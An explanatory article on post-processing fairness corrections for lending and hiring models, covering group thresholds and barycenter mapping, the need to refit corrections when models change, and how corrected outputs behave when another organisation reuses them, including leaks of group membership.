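# Why fairness corrections to a model's outputs fail when models are reused, combined or trained across organisations

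## What does it mean to correct a model's outputs for fairness?

Lenders use machine-learning models to decide who gets credit, and employers use them to sort job applications. These models learn from past records and can favour one group of people over another even if nobody intended it. Researchers in algorithmic fairness measure these differences and look for ways to reduce them. One standard tool is the post-processing correction, a rule fitted after training that changes a model's outputs so that they meet a fairness condition. The correction leaves the trained model, called the base model, unchanged.

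Corrections of this kind are easy to apply and need no access to the training process. But each one is designed for a particular model's outputs, and companies often retrain their models, replace them with a vendor's newer version, or pass the outputs to other companies, which feed them into their own models. Whether the results stay fair after such changes depends a good deal on how the correction works.

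### Two definitions of fairness

The sensitive attribute, Z, is the group membership used to judge fairness, such as sex or race. X stands for the other features the model uses, such as income or years in a job, and Y for the true outcome it tries to predict, such as whether a borrower repays. Leaving Z out of the model's inputs does not ensure fair outputs. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, called this approach "fairness through unawareness" and judged it ineffective because the remaining features often reveal Z.

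Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, holds when the model's output has the same distribution in every group. Put differently, the output is statistically independent of Z. For a yes-or-no decision this reduces to equal approval rates:

P(approve | Z = A) = P(approve | Z = B)

The gap is the difference between the two sides in percentage points. Practitioners usually tolerate a small one. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) follows a research convention that treats a gap under 10 points as broadly acceptable. It also notes that a US guideline on employment discrimination uses a ratio instead, counting a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

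Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed as an alternative, requires the model's output to be independent of Z only among people with the same true outcome. For loans, approval rates must match across groups among applicants who would repay, and also among applicants who would default. Every group then has the same false positive and false negative rates.

Critics have raised two objections to demographic parity. A lender could choose borrowers carefully in group A and carelessly in group B, approve the same percentage of each, and still pass the test. And if the groups really do repay at different rates, parity rules out even a perfect predictor. Xu and Strohmer (2022), in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, nevertheless build on parity because it is close to the legal idea of disparate impact (unintended discrimination through factors that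 correlate with the group). They answer the first objection by arguing that a correction which also minimises prediction error will select the best-ranked people in each group. That seems right, although it assumes that the model ranks people equally well in both groups. They answer the second objection only in part, by keeping the loss of accuracy as small as parity allows.

A useful model generally cannot satisfy both definitions. Suppose a share p of some group would repay. The group's approval rate is then

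(approval rate among repayers) × p + (approval rate among defaulters) × (1 − p)

Equalized odds requires the approval rate among people who repay to be the same in every group, and likewise the approval rate among people who don't. If p, the share of people who repay, differs between groups, their overall approval rates will differ too, unless repayers and non-repayers are approved at the same rate, in which case the decision carries no information about who repays. Somebody therefore has to choose a definition of fairness before fitting any correction. Most of what follows uses demographic parity, the definition Xu and Strohmer chose.

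### Three places to intervene

A developer can correct for fairness by changing the data, the training or the outputs. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by reweighting records or transforming features so that they reveal less about Z. In-processing changes the training. In one well-known version, a second model is trained to predict each person's group from the first model's predictions, and the first model is penalised whenever the second is correct. Post-processing adjusts the outputs after training.

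Post-processing was the most common of the three approaches in the 95 studies that *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) classified. It appeared in 45 of them, compared with 33 for pre-processing and 30 for in-processing (some studies counted more than once). It is attractive in practice because, as Narla points out, pre-processing and in-processing require access to the training pipeline. A company often lacks that access, for example when a vendor retrains the model on its own schedule or an online service returns only predictions.

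The literature often describes post-processing as "model-agnostic", as *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) does. The term is accurate but can mislead slightly, because the procedure for fitting a correction works on any model, while the fitted numbers are specific to one model.

### Changing decisions group by group

The simplest case is a base model that outputs only yes or no. Hardt and colleagues showed that, with two groups, four probabilities describe every possible correction: for each group, the chance of a final yes after the base model has approved someone, and the chance after it has rejected them. A small linear programme, a routine kind of optimisation, finds the four numbers that meet the fairness condition with the fewest errors. Fitting the correction requires statistics on decisions, groups and true outcomes,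 but not the features X.

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B are equally large, and the base model approves anyone with feature X = 1 and rejects everyone else. If 80% of group A and 40% of group B have X = 1, the gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points.

The correction turns a randomly chosen quarter of group A's approvals into rejections. In group B, it keeps all the approvals and turns a randomly chosen third of the rejections into approvals.

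| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model approves | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of a final yes after a base approval | 3/4 | 1 |
| Chance of a final yes after a base rejection | 0 | 1/3 |
| Final approval rate | 0.80 × 3/4 = 60% | 0.40 + 0.60 × 1/3 = 60% |

The correction reduces the gap to zero by changing the base model's decision for one person in five in each group. Any common approval rate between 40% and 80% would have changed the same number of decisions overall, but 60% has the advantage of keeping the lender's total number of loans the same.

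Many models produce a score rather than a decision, and the lender approves everyone above a cut-off. The correction can then use a separate cut-off for each group. For demographic parity, the analyst sets the cut-offs so that the same share of each group passes. Equalized odds is harder to achieve because two error rates must match across groups, and one cut-off per group is usually not enough. Hardt and colleagues solve this by allowing two cut-offs for a group. The lender approves people above both, rejects people below both, and approves those in between at random, with a probability chosen to make the error rates match.

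"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" compares lending rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive attribute. It assumes that a lender profits as long as fewer than 18% of borrowers default. Using one cut-off for everybody earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. These figures are for one score and one assumed cost of default, so they are better treated as an example than as a general estimate of how much profit fairness corrections lose.

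Group cut-offs are still in everyday use. Fairlearn, a widely used open-source fairness toolkit, offers them as ThresholdOptimizer, and Narla fitted that tool separately to each model in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to farm lending. Because the tool makes some decisions at random, repeated runs of the same experiment gave different results until Narla fixed the random seed in its prediction step as well as the seeds of the models themselves. Two applicants from the same group with the same score can therefore get different decisions. In the running example, one in four of A's base approvals is rejected at random.

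### Moving scores to a common distribution

The second method suits scores and other numerical predictions, such as salaries. For these, demographic parity requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in every group, not just the approval rate at one cut-off. The usual target is the common distribution that changes the original scores least.

Researchers make "least" precise with the Wasserstein distance. In the version used here, the squared Wasserstein distance between two distributions of scores is the smallest average squared distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. The Wasserstein barycenter is the distribution with the smallest average squared Wasserstein distance to all the groups' distributions, with each group weighted by its size. A transport map is the rule that moves one group's scores onto the barycenter with the smallest average squared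 change.

The correction then runs in four steps, which Xu and Strohmer set out as follows:

1. Fit the model, and find the distribution of its scores within each group.
2. Find the barycenter of those distributions.
3. Compute the transport map from each group's distribution to the barycenter.
4. Apply to each person's score the map that belongs to that person's group.

For a single numerical score the maps have a simple form, which Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, derived. Find the person's rank within their own group. Look up the score at that rank in every group. Average those scores, weighting by group size. In symbols, for two groups,

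corrected score = p_A · Q_A(u) + p_B · Q_B(u)

where u is the person's rank in their own group, as a fraction between 0 and 1, Q_A(u) and Q_B(u) are the scores found at that rank in each group, and p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the population. Suppose a model predicts a salary of 40,000 for a woman who stands at the 70th percentile among women, and the man at the 70th percentile among men gets a prediction of 50,000. With groups of equal size, both end up at 45,000. People keep their order within their own group, and equal ranks get equal predictions.

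There is a strong case for using the barycenter as the target. Chzhen and colleagues proved that if the base model is the best predictor under squared error, the corrected model is the best predictor among those that satisfy demographic parity. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) extends this kind of result to models learned from limited data.

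Fitting the maps also takes only a sample of people with known groups and features. It doesn't require their true outcomes, because only the distribution of scores matters. After correction, the expected largest difference between two groups' cumulative score distributions is below 6/√(N + 1), however bad the base model is, where N is the size of the smaller group's sample. If that sample has 10,000 people, the bound is about 0.06. The bound applies to the base model used in the fitting, on the population that the sample came from.

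On the running example, the barycenter method gives the same correction as before. We score a rejection as 0 and an approval as 1, and break ties in rank at random. The bottom 20% of ranks score 0 in both groups, so their average is 0. The top 40% score 1 in both groups, so their average is 1. In the middle 40%, A's members score 1 and B's score 0, so the average is ½, which the lender can treat as a fair coin toss. Half of A's approved applicants are in this middle band, so an approved member of A has a ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾ chance of approval after the correction. Two thirds of B's rejected applicants are in it, so a rejected member of B has a ⅔ × ½ = ⅓ chance.

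### The correction needs each person's group

Applying the correction requires knowing each applicant's group. Suppose the base model rejects two applicants with X = 0, one from each group. The correction gives the applicant from group B a one-in-three chance of approval and the applicant from group A no chance. The barycenter method also requires knowing the group, since a person's rank and transport map both depend on it. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression*, call this the attribute-aware setting, in which Z is available both when fitting the correction and when making predictions.

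Some newer corrections drop the second half of that requirement. FRAPPÉ, a method Zhao and Ng describe, adds a term to the base model's output. The term is computed from a person's features, so the method uses Z only during fitting. *CAFP* (2026) averages the model's outputs over the different groups a person might have belonged to, which removes the direct influence of group membership.

Neither would fix the running example, though. The base model there doesn't use the group, so averaging over groups changes nothing. If a correction uses only X, approving a share q₁ of people with X = 1 and a share q₀ of the rest, the gap is 0.4 × (q₁ − q₀), which is zero only when q₁ equals q₀, that is, when the lender ignores X. Richer features would allow more options, but the threshold and barycenter methods by design require Z for every decision.

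### The claim under examination

Xu and Strohmer, two mathematicians at the University of California, Davis, base a broader objection on this dependence. They argue that post-processing lacks flexibility in model selection, modification and composition. Anyone comparing several models, or several versions of one, has to repeat the correction for each before comparing the fair results. Composition means feeding one model's output into another. In their example, one organisation corrects its model's outputs and passes them to a second organisation, which uses them as an input to its own model. If that model takes any other inputs, its owner still needs access to everyone's sensitive attribute, and this, they write, makes the first organisation's correction "meaningless".

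The objection about selection and modification is that the correction has to be repeated. The objection about composition is much stronger, since it is that even a properly done correction stops serving its purpose once the outputs are passed on. A person could accept the first and reject the second. Xu and Strohmer conclude from both that, with learning increasingly spread over many parties, a fair data representation is more widely applicable than a correction to outputs. A fair data representation is a transformed version of the data, made once before training, that is meant to make any model trained on it fair.

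## Why must the correction be refitted for every new or changed model?

Xu and Strohmer start from a problem that involves no particular model. Among all functions f(X, Z) whose values are independent of the sensitive attribute, find the one that predicts Y with the smallest average squared error. The solution runs through the conditional expectation E(Y|X,Z), which is the average outcome among people with the same features and the same group. For loans, it is the true repayment rate of applicants who look identical on paper. The squared error of any f splits into two parts:

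average of (Y − f)² = average of (Y − E(Y|X,Z))² + average of (E(Y|X,Z) − f)²

The first part is noise that is the same for every function f of X and Z, so the best fair predictor is the fair function closest to E(Y|X,Z). Moving each group's values of E(Y|X,Z) onto the groups' barycenter produces this function. This ideal correction depends only on the population, so every lender with the same applicants would use the same one.

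Nobody knows E(Y|X,Z), though. A lender picks a type of model, trains it, and gets an estimate f′(X,Z). The correction then looks for the fair function f that minimises

average of (f′(X,Z) − f(X,Z))²

and its transport maps start from the distribution of f′ in each group. A different type of model or a different training sample gives a different f′, and so different maps. This is why Xu and Strohmer call the correction "model-dependent".

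How well an old correction works for a new model depends on how far each group's distribution of scores has moved, because the maps depend only on those distributions. A retrained model could score many individuals differently and still meet parity under the old correction, provided both groups' distributions stayed the same. Two models that both estimated E(Y|X,Z) perfectly would share one correction.

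### The old correction on a new model

In the running example, the base model approved 80% of group A and 40% of group B. The correction kept three quarters of A's approvals and turned a third of B's rejections into approvals. Suppose the lender leaves those numbers in place and swaps in a new model that approves a share a of group A and a share b of group B. The final approval rates are

group A: ¾ × a

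group B: b + ⅓ × (1 − b)

| New model's approval rates (A, B) | After the old correction (A, B) | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 40% (unchanged) | 60%, 60% | 0 |
| 70%, 50% | 52.5%, 66.7% | 14 points, favouring B |
| 60%, 60% | 45%, 73.3% | 28 points, favouring B |
| 90%, 30% | 67.5%, 53.3% | 14 points, favouring A |

The model in the second row is fairer than the original, with a gap of 20 points instead of 40. The old correction still adjusts for a 40-point gap, so it overshoots. In the third row, it creates a 28-point gap in a model that had none. In the last row, retraining widened the gap to 60 points, and the old correction still helps by reducing it to 14. An outdated correction therefore does the most harm when the new model is fairer than the old one.

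The formulas also show how much change a lender can tolerate. A one-point change in the base model's approval rate moves the final rate by 0.75 points for A and 0.67 points for B. If the two rates move by equal amounts in opposite directions, the base model's gap has to change by about 14 points before the corrected gap exceeds the 10 points that researchers conventionally accept.

A freshly fitted correction does much less damage to a fair model. Narla fitted group cut-offs to four models whose gaps were already below 5 points. The gap grew in three of them, but the largest increase was from 0.9 to 3.1 points.

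### How far do real changes move the gap?

Switching to a different type of model can be enough to require a new correction. On records of Florida defendants, used to predict reoffending, Narla's uncorrected logistic regression had a racial gap of 38.5 points and the random forest had one of 20.2, counting only groups with at least 30 people in the test data. A correction fitted to the first model could easily overshoot on the second. On law-school records, however, three types of model had gaps between 32.9 and 34.2 points, and on census income data the gaps were between 27.6 and 30.2. An old correction might still have worked after a switch there, although similar gaps don't guarantee similar approval rates.

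The longest record of updates to a model already in use comes from medicine. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2013 data from US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, and followed them until 2023. The study covered 1.7 million operations. The researchers left one copy of each model unchanged. Whenever the other copy's predicted risks drifted away from the observed rates, a monitoring procedure recalibrated it, rescaling the predicted risks to match those rates. This happened twice for the mortality model, six times for readmission and four times for pneumonia.

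The updates had no consistent effect on fairness. For readmission, they brought the accuracy gap between women and men back to nearly its original size. For pneumonia, they did not change the accuracy gap but improved calibration more for men than for women, which restored a calibration gap that had been closing. Davis and colleagues think this is probably because men made up about 90% of the patients, so an update aimed at the whole population mostly suited men. The study is good evidence that routine updates affect groups differently, in directions that are hard to predict. But none of its models carried a fairness correction, and it measured gaps in accuracy and calibration rather than approval rates, so it can't be used to estimate how many points a lender's old correction would miss by.

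Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, compared regularly updated models with the unchanged originals on census employment data from 29 US states over ten survey waves. On average, updating changed the gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by −0.69 points when every record counted equally, and by +0.53 points when they used the survey's population weights. Both changes are small, and even their sign depends on the weighting. These averages can hide larger changes in some states or waves.

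Compression is a less obvious change, because developers often treat the smaller model as a cheaper version of the same one. In *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026), a small model learned to imitate a larger one on census income data. The demographic parity gap between the sexes barely changed, from 18.0 to 17.6 points, and the racial gap rose from 24.0 to 25.6. The racial gap in error rates grew more, from 43.1 to 49.0 points. The racial figures are rough because the test included groups with as few as 20 people. These shifts are minor for a correction aimed at demographic parity, but the rise of about six points in the error-rate gap is large for one aimed at equalized odds.

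The compression method also seems to matter. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) tested OpenAI's Whisper speech-recognition models. Deleting half of the large model's weights more than doubled one gap between Black and Asian speakers, while storing the weights at lower precision changed the gaps little. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites two earlier comparisons of language models that also found deleting weights riskier than lowering their precision. But it calls the overall effect of compression on bias an open question, with results that differ by method, field and group.

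The gap can also change while the model stays the same. If the applicants change so that 70% of group A and 50% of group B have X = 1, the original model now approves 70% and 50%, and the old correction leaves the same 14-point gap as in the table. Davis and colleagues saw this kind of drift in the copies that nobody updated, where the accuracy gap between women and men widened for all three outcomes. The change may be smaller in credit scoring, where *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports a racial parity gap of about 1 to 3 points across test years that included a simulated recession. Changes in the applicants also cause problems for fair representations, so this weakness is not specific to output corrections.

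A new approval threshold requires refitting only for some types of correction. Group cut-offs equalise approval rates at one overall level of lending, so a lender that wants to approve 40% of applicants instead of 60% needs new cut-offs for both groups. The barycenter correction equalises the whole distribution of scores across groups, so any single cut-off on the corrected scores passes the same share of each group, and the lender can change it without refitting the correction.

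The measured shifts from updating and compression are mostly a few points, well below the 14-point shift that would use up a 10-point tolerance in the running example. Swapping model types can cause a shift larger than 14 points. A lender that measures the gap after every change therefore does not need to refit the correction every time to maintain parity.

That check is easy to run for demographic parity because it needs only decisions and group membership. Narla proposes a running alarm that adds up how far the gap exceeds the tolerance in each period. In a simulation that moved each corrected model's gap 60% of the way back to its original size, the alarm flagged, within eight periods, all five models that had met the 10-point convention and then drifted clearly past it. Nobody has yet tested it on drift in a deployed system.

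Checking equalized odds is harder, since the auditor must wait for true outcomes. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits, each with 1,250 labelled cases per period, to test whether updating had changed the gap in true positive rates by more than half a point. A standard statistical method was inconclusive in 1,919 of them. A variant that was conclusive more often gave an answer in 419 audits, and 43 of those answers were wrong. An auditor who only wants to rule out a large change would need less data.

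### Corrections on top of corrections

The 60%, 60% row in the table can also arise without retraining, if someone applies the same correction twice. For instance, a vendor may start correcting its scores while the lender, unaware of this, continues to correct them too. The second correction turns a quarter of A's remaining approvals into rejections and a third of B's remaining rejections into approvals.

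Order matters for the same reason. A step applied before the correction changes the distribution that the correction was fitted to. Suppose the lender reduces lending by rejecting a random quarter of all approved applicants. If it does this after the fairness correction, both groups' approval rates fall from 60% to 45% and parity holds. If it does this first, the uncorrected approval rates fall from 80% and 40% to 60% and 30%. The correction, still fitted to the old rates, then produces 45% for group A and 53.3% for group B, a gap of about 8 points. A step applied after the correction preserves parity if it treats equal corrected outputs alike and uses no other information about the applicant.

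Calibration raises the same issue. In *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Nagireddy, Ju and colleagues (2023) ask whether it should come before or after a fairness correction, but they don't test it. For the barycenter method, the mathematics gives part of the answer. Rescaling everyone's corrected scores by one common rule preserves parity. But if members of group B repay less often than members of group A with the same corrected score, calibrating each group separately would lower B's scores and reopen the gap. Calibrating before the correction secures parity, but the final scores no longer match each group's repayment rate.

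Nagireddy and colleagues tested stacks of up to three fairness methods on seven datasets. When a first method, applied to the training data, had made a very unfair model nearly fair, adding another method often pushed the model well past parity, so that it disadvantaged the group it had originally favoured. When the first method had left a substantial gap, a type of output correction called reject option classification narrowed it every time.

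In these experiments each method was working on the current model, so outdated numbers can't explain the overshooting. A more likely cause is the design of reject option classification. It takes the cases the model is least sure about and decides them in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the other, even if little is left to correct.

Some corrections avoid the problem of order. Soen, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Wrapping for Black-box Predictions*, adjust a predicted probability u by a factor α, which may differ from person to person:

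new probability = u^α / (u^α + (1 − u)^α)

This raises the odds, u/(1 − u), to the power α. Applying a second correction with factor β gives the same result as a single correction with factor α × β, and the order doesn't matter once both factors are set. A developer can undo the correction by applying 1/α. But the procedure fits α to one model's predictions, so this family of corrections, like any other, must be refitted for a new model.

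### What refitting costs

The correction should be refitted on records that were not used to train the base model. Otherwise it can fail even when it is fitted to the right model, because a model's scores on its training records can differ from its scores on new people. The difference is large for random forests, which fit their training records almost perfectly. On a set of student grades, cut-offs that Narla fitted to the training records raised a random forest's gap from 23.5 to 36.3 points, while cut-offs fitted to records held back from training reduced it to 0.7. On health survey data, cut-offs fitted to the training records raised the gap from 8.9 to 25.3 points, while those fitted to held-back records lowered it from 8.6 to 3.7.

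It is risky for a lender to compare uncorrected models and then correct only the most accurate, because the accuracy lost to correction varies between models. On the law-school records, cut-offs reduced the gap by 96 to 97% for all three types of model, but accuracy fell by 15.9 points for gradient boosting (a method that combines many small decision trees), 14.8 for logistic regression and only 1.0 for the random forest. Some of this loss is unrelated to fairness, because Narla's tool also switched to a different measure of accuracy when it chose the cut-offs. Still, the results support Xu and Strohmer's argument that a fair comparison of models requires correcting each one.

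They also measured how long this takes on a 2019 laptop, using the exact barycenter method of Chzhen and colleagues as the correction. The task was to predict law students' grades in one dataset, LSAC, and crime rates in American communities in the other, CRIME.

| | Correcting a linear regression | Correcting a neural network | Building the representation, once |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAC (18,408 training records) | 6,381 seconds | 6,351 seconds | 0.81 seconds |
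| CRIME (997 training records) | 78.2 seconds | 78.3 seconds | 3.7 seconds |

The difference grows with every training run. Let T be the time to train all the models under comparison once, C the time to correct them all, and R the time to build the representation. For N runs the totals are

representation: R + N × T

correction: N × (T + C)

With both models on LSAC, N runs would take 0.81 + N × 104.2 seconds with the representation and N × (105.7 + 12,732) seconds with the correction. Ten runs would take about 17 minutes with the representation and almost 36 hours with the correction.

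The formula is right, but the value of C is misleading. Xu and Strohmer also built a fast output correction, which matches only the averages and the spread of the groups' scores. They report an average of 0.81 seconds on LSAC for their methods, including this one. If C is 0.81 seconds per model, ten runs with the correction take about 15 seconds longer than with the representation, out of more than 17 minutes. Nearly all of the reported advantage therefore comes from comparing a fast method with a slow one, rather than from where in the process the correction takes place.

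The exact method's 6,380 seconds probably reflect the particular program rather than the method itself. For a single score, most of the work is sorting, and a laptop sorts 20,000 numbers in a fraction of a second. Group cut-offs are also quick to fit for parity, since this mostly involves sorting scores and counting. Most of the effort of refitting is more likely to go into collecting fresh data and group labels and checking the result.

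There is some evidence that users of a fair representation don't have to refit the correction for each new model. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) trained a fair representation together with a classifier, then discarded the classifier and trained a new one on the same representation without any fairness condition. On tabular and text data, the gap in true positive rates changed by at most 0.51 points. Xu and Strohmer's argument predicts this result, but the test was limited because the new classifier was a small network, not a radically different kind of model.

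The representation only has to be learned once as long as the data and the fairness requirement stay the same. *AdapFair* (2024) compares what different methods must retrain when the applicant population, the task or the fairness requirement changes. It reports that a correction to outputs that targets demographic parity requires retraining only the correction, while four earlier methods that transform the data require retraining both the transformation and the model trained on it. AdapFair's own method also transforms the data but leaves the model unchanged, so methods that transform the data don't always require retraining the model.

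Xu and Strohmer's representation makes retraining hard to avoid, at least the first time, because a model trained on the original data must be trained again on the transformed data before it can benefit. Their formula omits this step because they assume the lender is training models anyway. A bank that buys scores from a vendor isn't training models, and it usually can't retrain the vendor's. But when the vendor releases a new version, the bank can refit its correction without the vendor's help, using a sample of new scores and the applicants' groups.

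## What happens when corrected outputs become another organisation's inputs?

A model's owner is responsible for refitting its correction. Xu and Strohmer call organisation 1's correction "meaningless" once organisation 2 receives the corrected outputs and combines them with other inputs. Those inputs may differ between groups, so organisation 2 has to make its own correction, using the group labels that organisation 1 was trying to keep from it.

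This combines a privacy claim, that organisation 2 needs Z after all, with a fairness claim, that organisation 2's decisions can have a gap even though organisation 1 removed its own. How far each is true depends on what organisation 2 adds.

In the running example, suppose a scoring company owns the base model and sells its corrected decisions to a lender as recommendations. The base model recommends everyone with X = 1. The correction withdraws a random quarter of group A's recommendations and recommends a random third of group B's rejected applicants. This moves the recommendation rate from 80% in A and 40% in B to 60% in both.

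### When the lender uses only the recommendation

If the lender bases its decisions only on the recommendation, parity carries over to those decisions, as it does to any later step that uses only the corrected outputs. Xu and Strohmer accept this exception and add that the company's output would then amount to a fair data representation.

The exception is common, at least in housing. According to the National Consumer Law Center (2025), American landlords may see only a score or a yes-or-no recommendation from a tenant-screening company, and they often follow it blindly. CRE Daily's *AI Tenant Screening Worsens Housing Access, Discrimination* cites a survey by the advocacy group TechEquity in which two-thirds of landlords used screening tools and 37% relied solely on the algorithm's recommendation.

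One applicant, Mary Louis, received an email saying that her credit score was too low for the flat she wanted. She learned only months later that the owners had used a screening service from SafeRent Solutions (Shelterforce, 2025). Fortune (2024) reported that SafeRent scored applicants but left the decision to the landlord, and that its lawyers could not persuade the judge to dismiss the main claims on that ground. A landlord who simply follows the scores passes on any gap between groups, and would also pass on parity if the screening company corrected its scores to achieve it.

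For the correction to carry over, the lender's applicants must resemble the people to whom the company fitted it. Suppose X = 1 means owning a home, and the lender serves only homeowners. The company recommends 75% of group A's homeowners and all of group B's, so the lender has a 25-point gap in favour of group B without adding anything of its own.

The other problem is that equalized odds is defined for a particular true outcome. If the company has equalised its error rates across groups for predicting loan defaults, a landlord who uses the same output to predict unpaid rent has no guarantee that the error rates for rent will be equal.

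### When the lender adds information of its own

Suppose the lender adds an input W, which is 1 if, for example, a person has been in the same job for two years or more. W is 1 for 70% of group A and 30% of group B, and within each group it is independent of X and of the recommendation. The lender approves people who have both a recommendation and W = 1.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
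| With corrected recommendations | 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% | 0.60 × 0.30 = 18% | 24 points |
| With uncorrected recommendations | 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% | 0.40 × 0.30 = 12% | 44 points |

"Meaningless" is too strong as a statement about fairness here, because the company's correction takes 20 points off the lender's gap. The remaining gap comes entirely from W. The uncorrected recommendations favoured group A by 2 to 1 and W favours it by 7 to 3, so together they favoured it by 14 to 3. The correction removes the 2-to-1 factor and leaves 7 to 3.

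*Fair Pipelines* (2017) derives a similar multiplication rule for two-stage hiring, under certain assumptions. It uses equal opportunity, the part of equalized odds that concerns only people with a favourable true outcome. In one of its examples, the employer tries to fix a bias at the interview stage, but the hiring stage cancels the fix.

But the correction can also widen the lender's gap. Suppose W were reversed, so that it is 1 for 30% of group A and 70% of group B. With uncorrected recommendations, the lender would approve 24% of A and 28% of B, a gap of 4 points. With corrected recommendations, it would approve 18% and 42%, a gap of 24 points. The group differences in the recommendations and in W had nearly cancelled out, and the company removed the difference in the recommendations. It could not have known this would widen the gap, because it never sees W.

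Student lending has a documented example of an input like W. Until September 2017, the lender Earnest scored applicants for refinancing partly on the cohort default rate, a US Department of Education figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement from July 2025, alleges that using this rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised. Earnest denied the allegations and paid $2.5 million. The default rate was a public statistic that nobody had corrected for fairness, so the case illustrates the added input rather than the corrected one. The case also suggests that lenders may not look for the problem, since the Attorney General alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. The settlement requires tests every year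 and after events such as a model update.

In hiring, a score supplied by another company may already give groups nearly equal selection rates. Eightfold, which sells hiring software, gives employers a Match Score from 0 to 5 for each applicant. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares selection rates under this score and finds that every racial group's rate was at least 95.7% of the most favoured group's. When race and gender were combined, the figure was at least 90.6%. Both figures are well above the 80% threshold in the US employment guideline. The score reached them without any correction to its outputs, so they illustrate a nearly fair upstream score but are not evidence that corrections work.

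These figures describe the score, not whom employers hire. Suppose an employer adds a screening step that passes the less favoured group at 85% of the other group's rate. If the two steps are independent within each group, the combined ratio could be as low as 0.906 × 0.85, or 77%, which is below the 80% threshold even though each step alone is above it.

How employers use the score is in dispute. In a *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, two job applicants allege that employers typically look only at highly ranked candidates and often discard the rest before anyone reads their applications. Eightfold disputes the claims (Kulp, 2026). The case is in federal court, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), and concerns consumer-reporting law rather than discrimination. Workday, another supplier, must face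 bias claims in a separate case over software that allegedly weeded out applicants at other companies, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

### When the lender also sees the original features

The second organisation often holds some of the same information as the first. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, build this into their model of a hiring tool that relies on outside services:

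final prediction = h(x, f₁(x), …, fₙ(x))

Here x is the candidate's information, f₁ to fₙ are the outside services' models, and h is the tool's own model. The tool receives both the services' outputs and the features used to produce them.

If the lender receives X as well as the recommendation, the company's correction lets it infer some people's group. The company recommends every member of group B who has X = 1, so a person with X = 1 and no recommendation must be in group A. It recommends nobody in group A who has X = 0, so a person with X = 0 and a recommendation must be in group B.

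| X | Recommended? | Share of group A | Share of group B | Chance of being in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | No | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | Yes | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 0 | No | 20% | 40% | 33% |

The lender can infer Z with certainty for one person in five in each group, even though it has no group labels and the recommendation alone carries no information about Z.

An auditor who tests only how accurately applicants' groups can be guessed could easily miss this leak. Guesses from X alone are right 70% of the time, and adding the recommendation doesn't change that figure because the best guess for every applicant stays the same. But the recommendation makes a fifth of the guesses completely certain, whereas no guess from X alone is more than 75% certain.

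An output that is independent of Z overall can still depend on Z among people with the same X. For example, the chance of a recommendation is 60% in both groups, but among people with X = 1, it is 75% in group A and 100% in group B.

More careful engineering by the company would not solve this. In this example, a correction based on X alone can reach parity only by ignoring X. Any useful correction therefore has to treat some people with the same X differently according to their group, and anyone who can see X can look for that difference.

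When the outputs are numerical scores, the correction can reveal every person's group. In the earlier salary example, the barycenter correction moved a woman's prediction of 40,000 and a man's of 50,000 to 45,000. If the difference between men and women is 10,000 at every percentile, the correction adds 5,000 to every woman's prediction and subtracts 5,000 from every man's. An employer who can obtain or reproduce the original predictions can then tell each person's sex from whether their prediction went up or down.

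Ordinary training can also pick up the signal without the lender trying to infer anyone's group. Suppose that among people with X = 1, 90% of group A and 80% of group B repay, and the lender has repayment records for people with and without a recommendation. Those without one are all in group A, so 90% of them repay. Those with one are 60% A and 40% B, so 86% repay. A model trained to predict repayment will therefore give higher scores to people the company did not recommend. The company withdrew its recommendations at random, so a missing recommendation predicts repayment only because it reveals the person's group.

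Xu and Strohmer recognise that, in their own method, making the features independent of Z is not enough if the downstream model also has access to Z and the outcome depends on it. In their extreme case, the outcome is a multiple of Z, so a perfect predictor reproduces Z exactly. Their main version of the fair representation therefore changes the training outcomes as well as the features.

*Dikaios* (2022) shows that an attacker can also infer a person's group from uncorrected outputs, because a model's predictions can differ visibly between groups even when the sensitive attribute was not in the training data. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025) describes both this type of attack and attacks that examine a model's internal features. A parity correction blocks the simplest attack, in which the attacker sees only the outputs, but gives new information to anyone who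 also has the original features.

*Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (2022) presents an attack that uses the outputs of a model that has been made fair to reconstruct the sensitive attributes of people in its training data. The attacker only needs to query the model. The attacked models no longer use the sensitive attribute when they make predictions, whereas a group-by-group correction uses it for every decision, so it exposes the attributes of new applicants as well as those of people in the training data.

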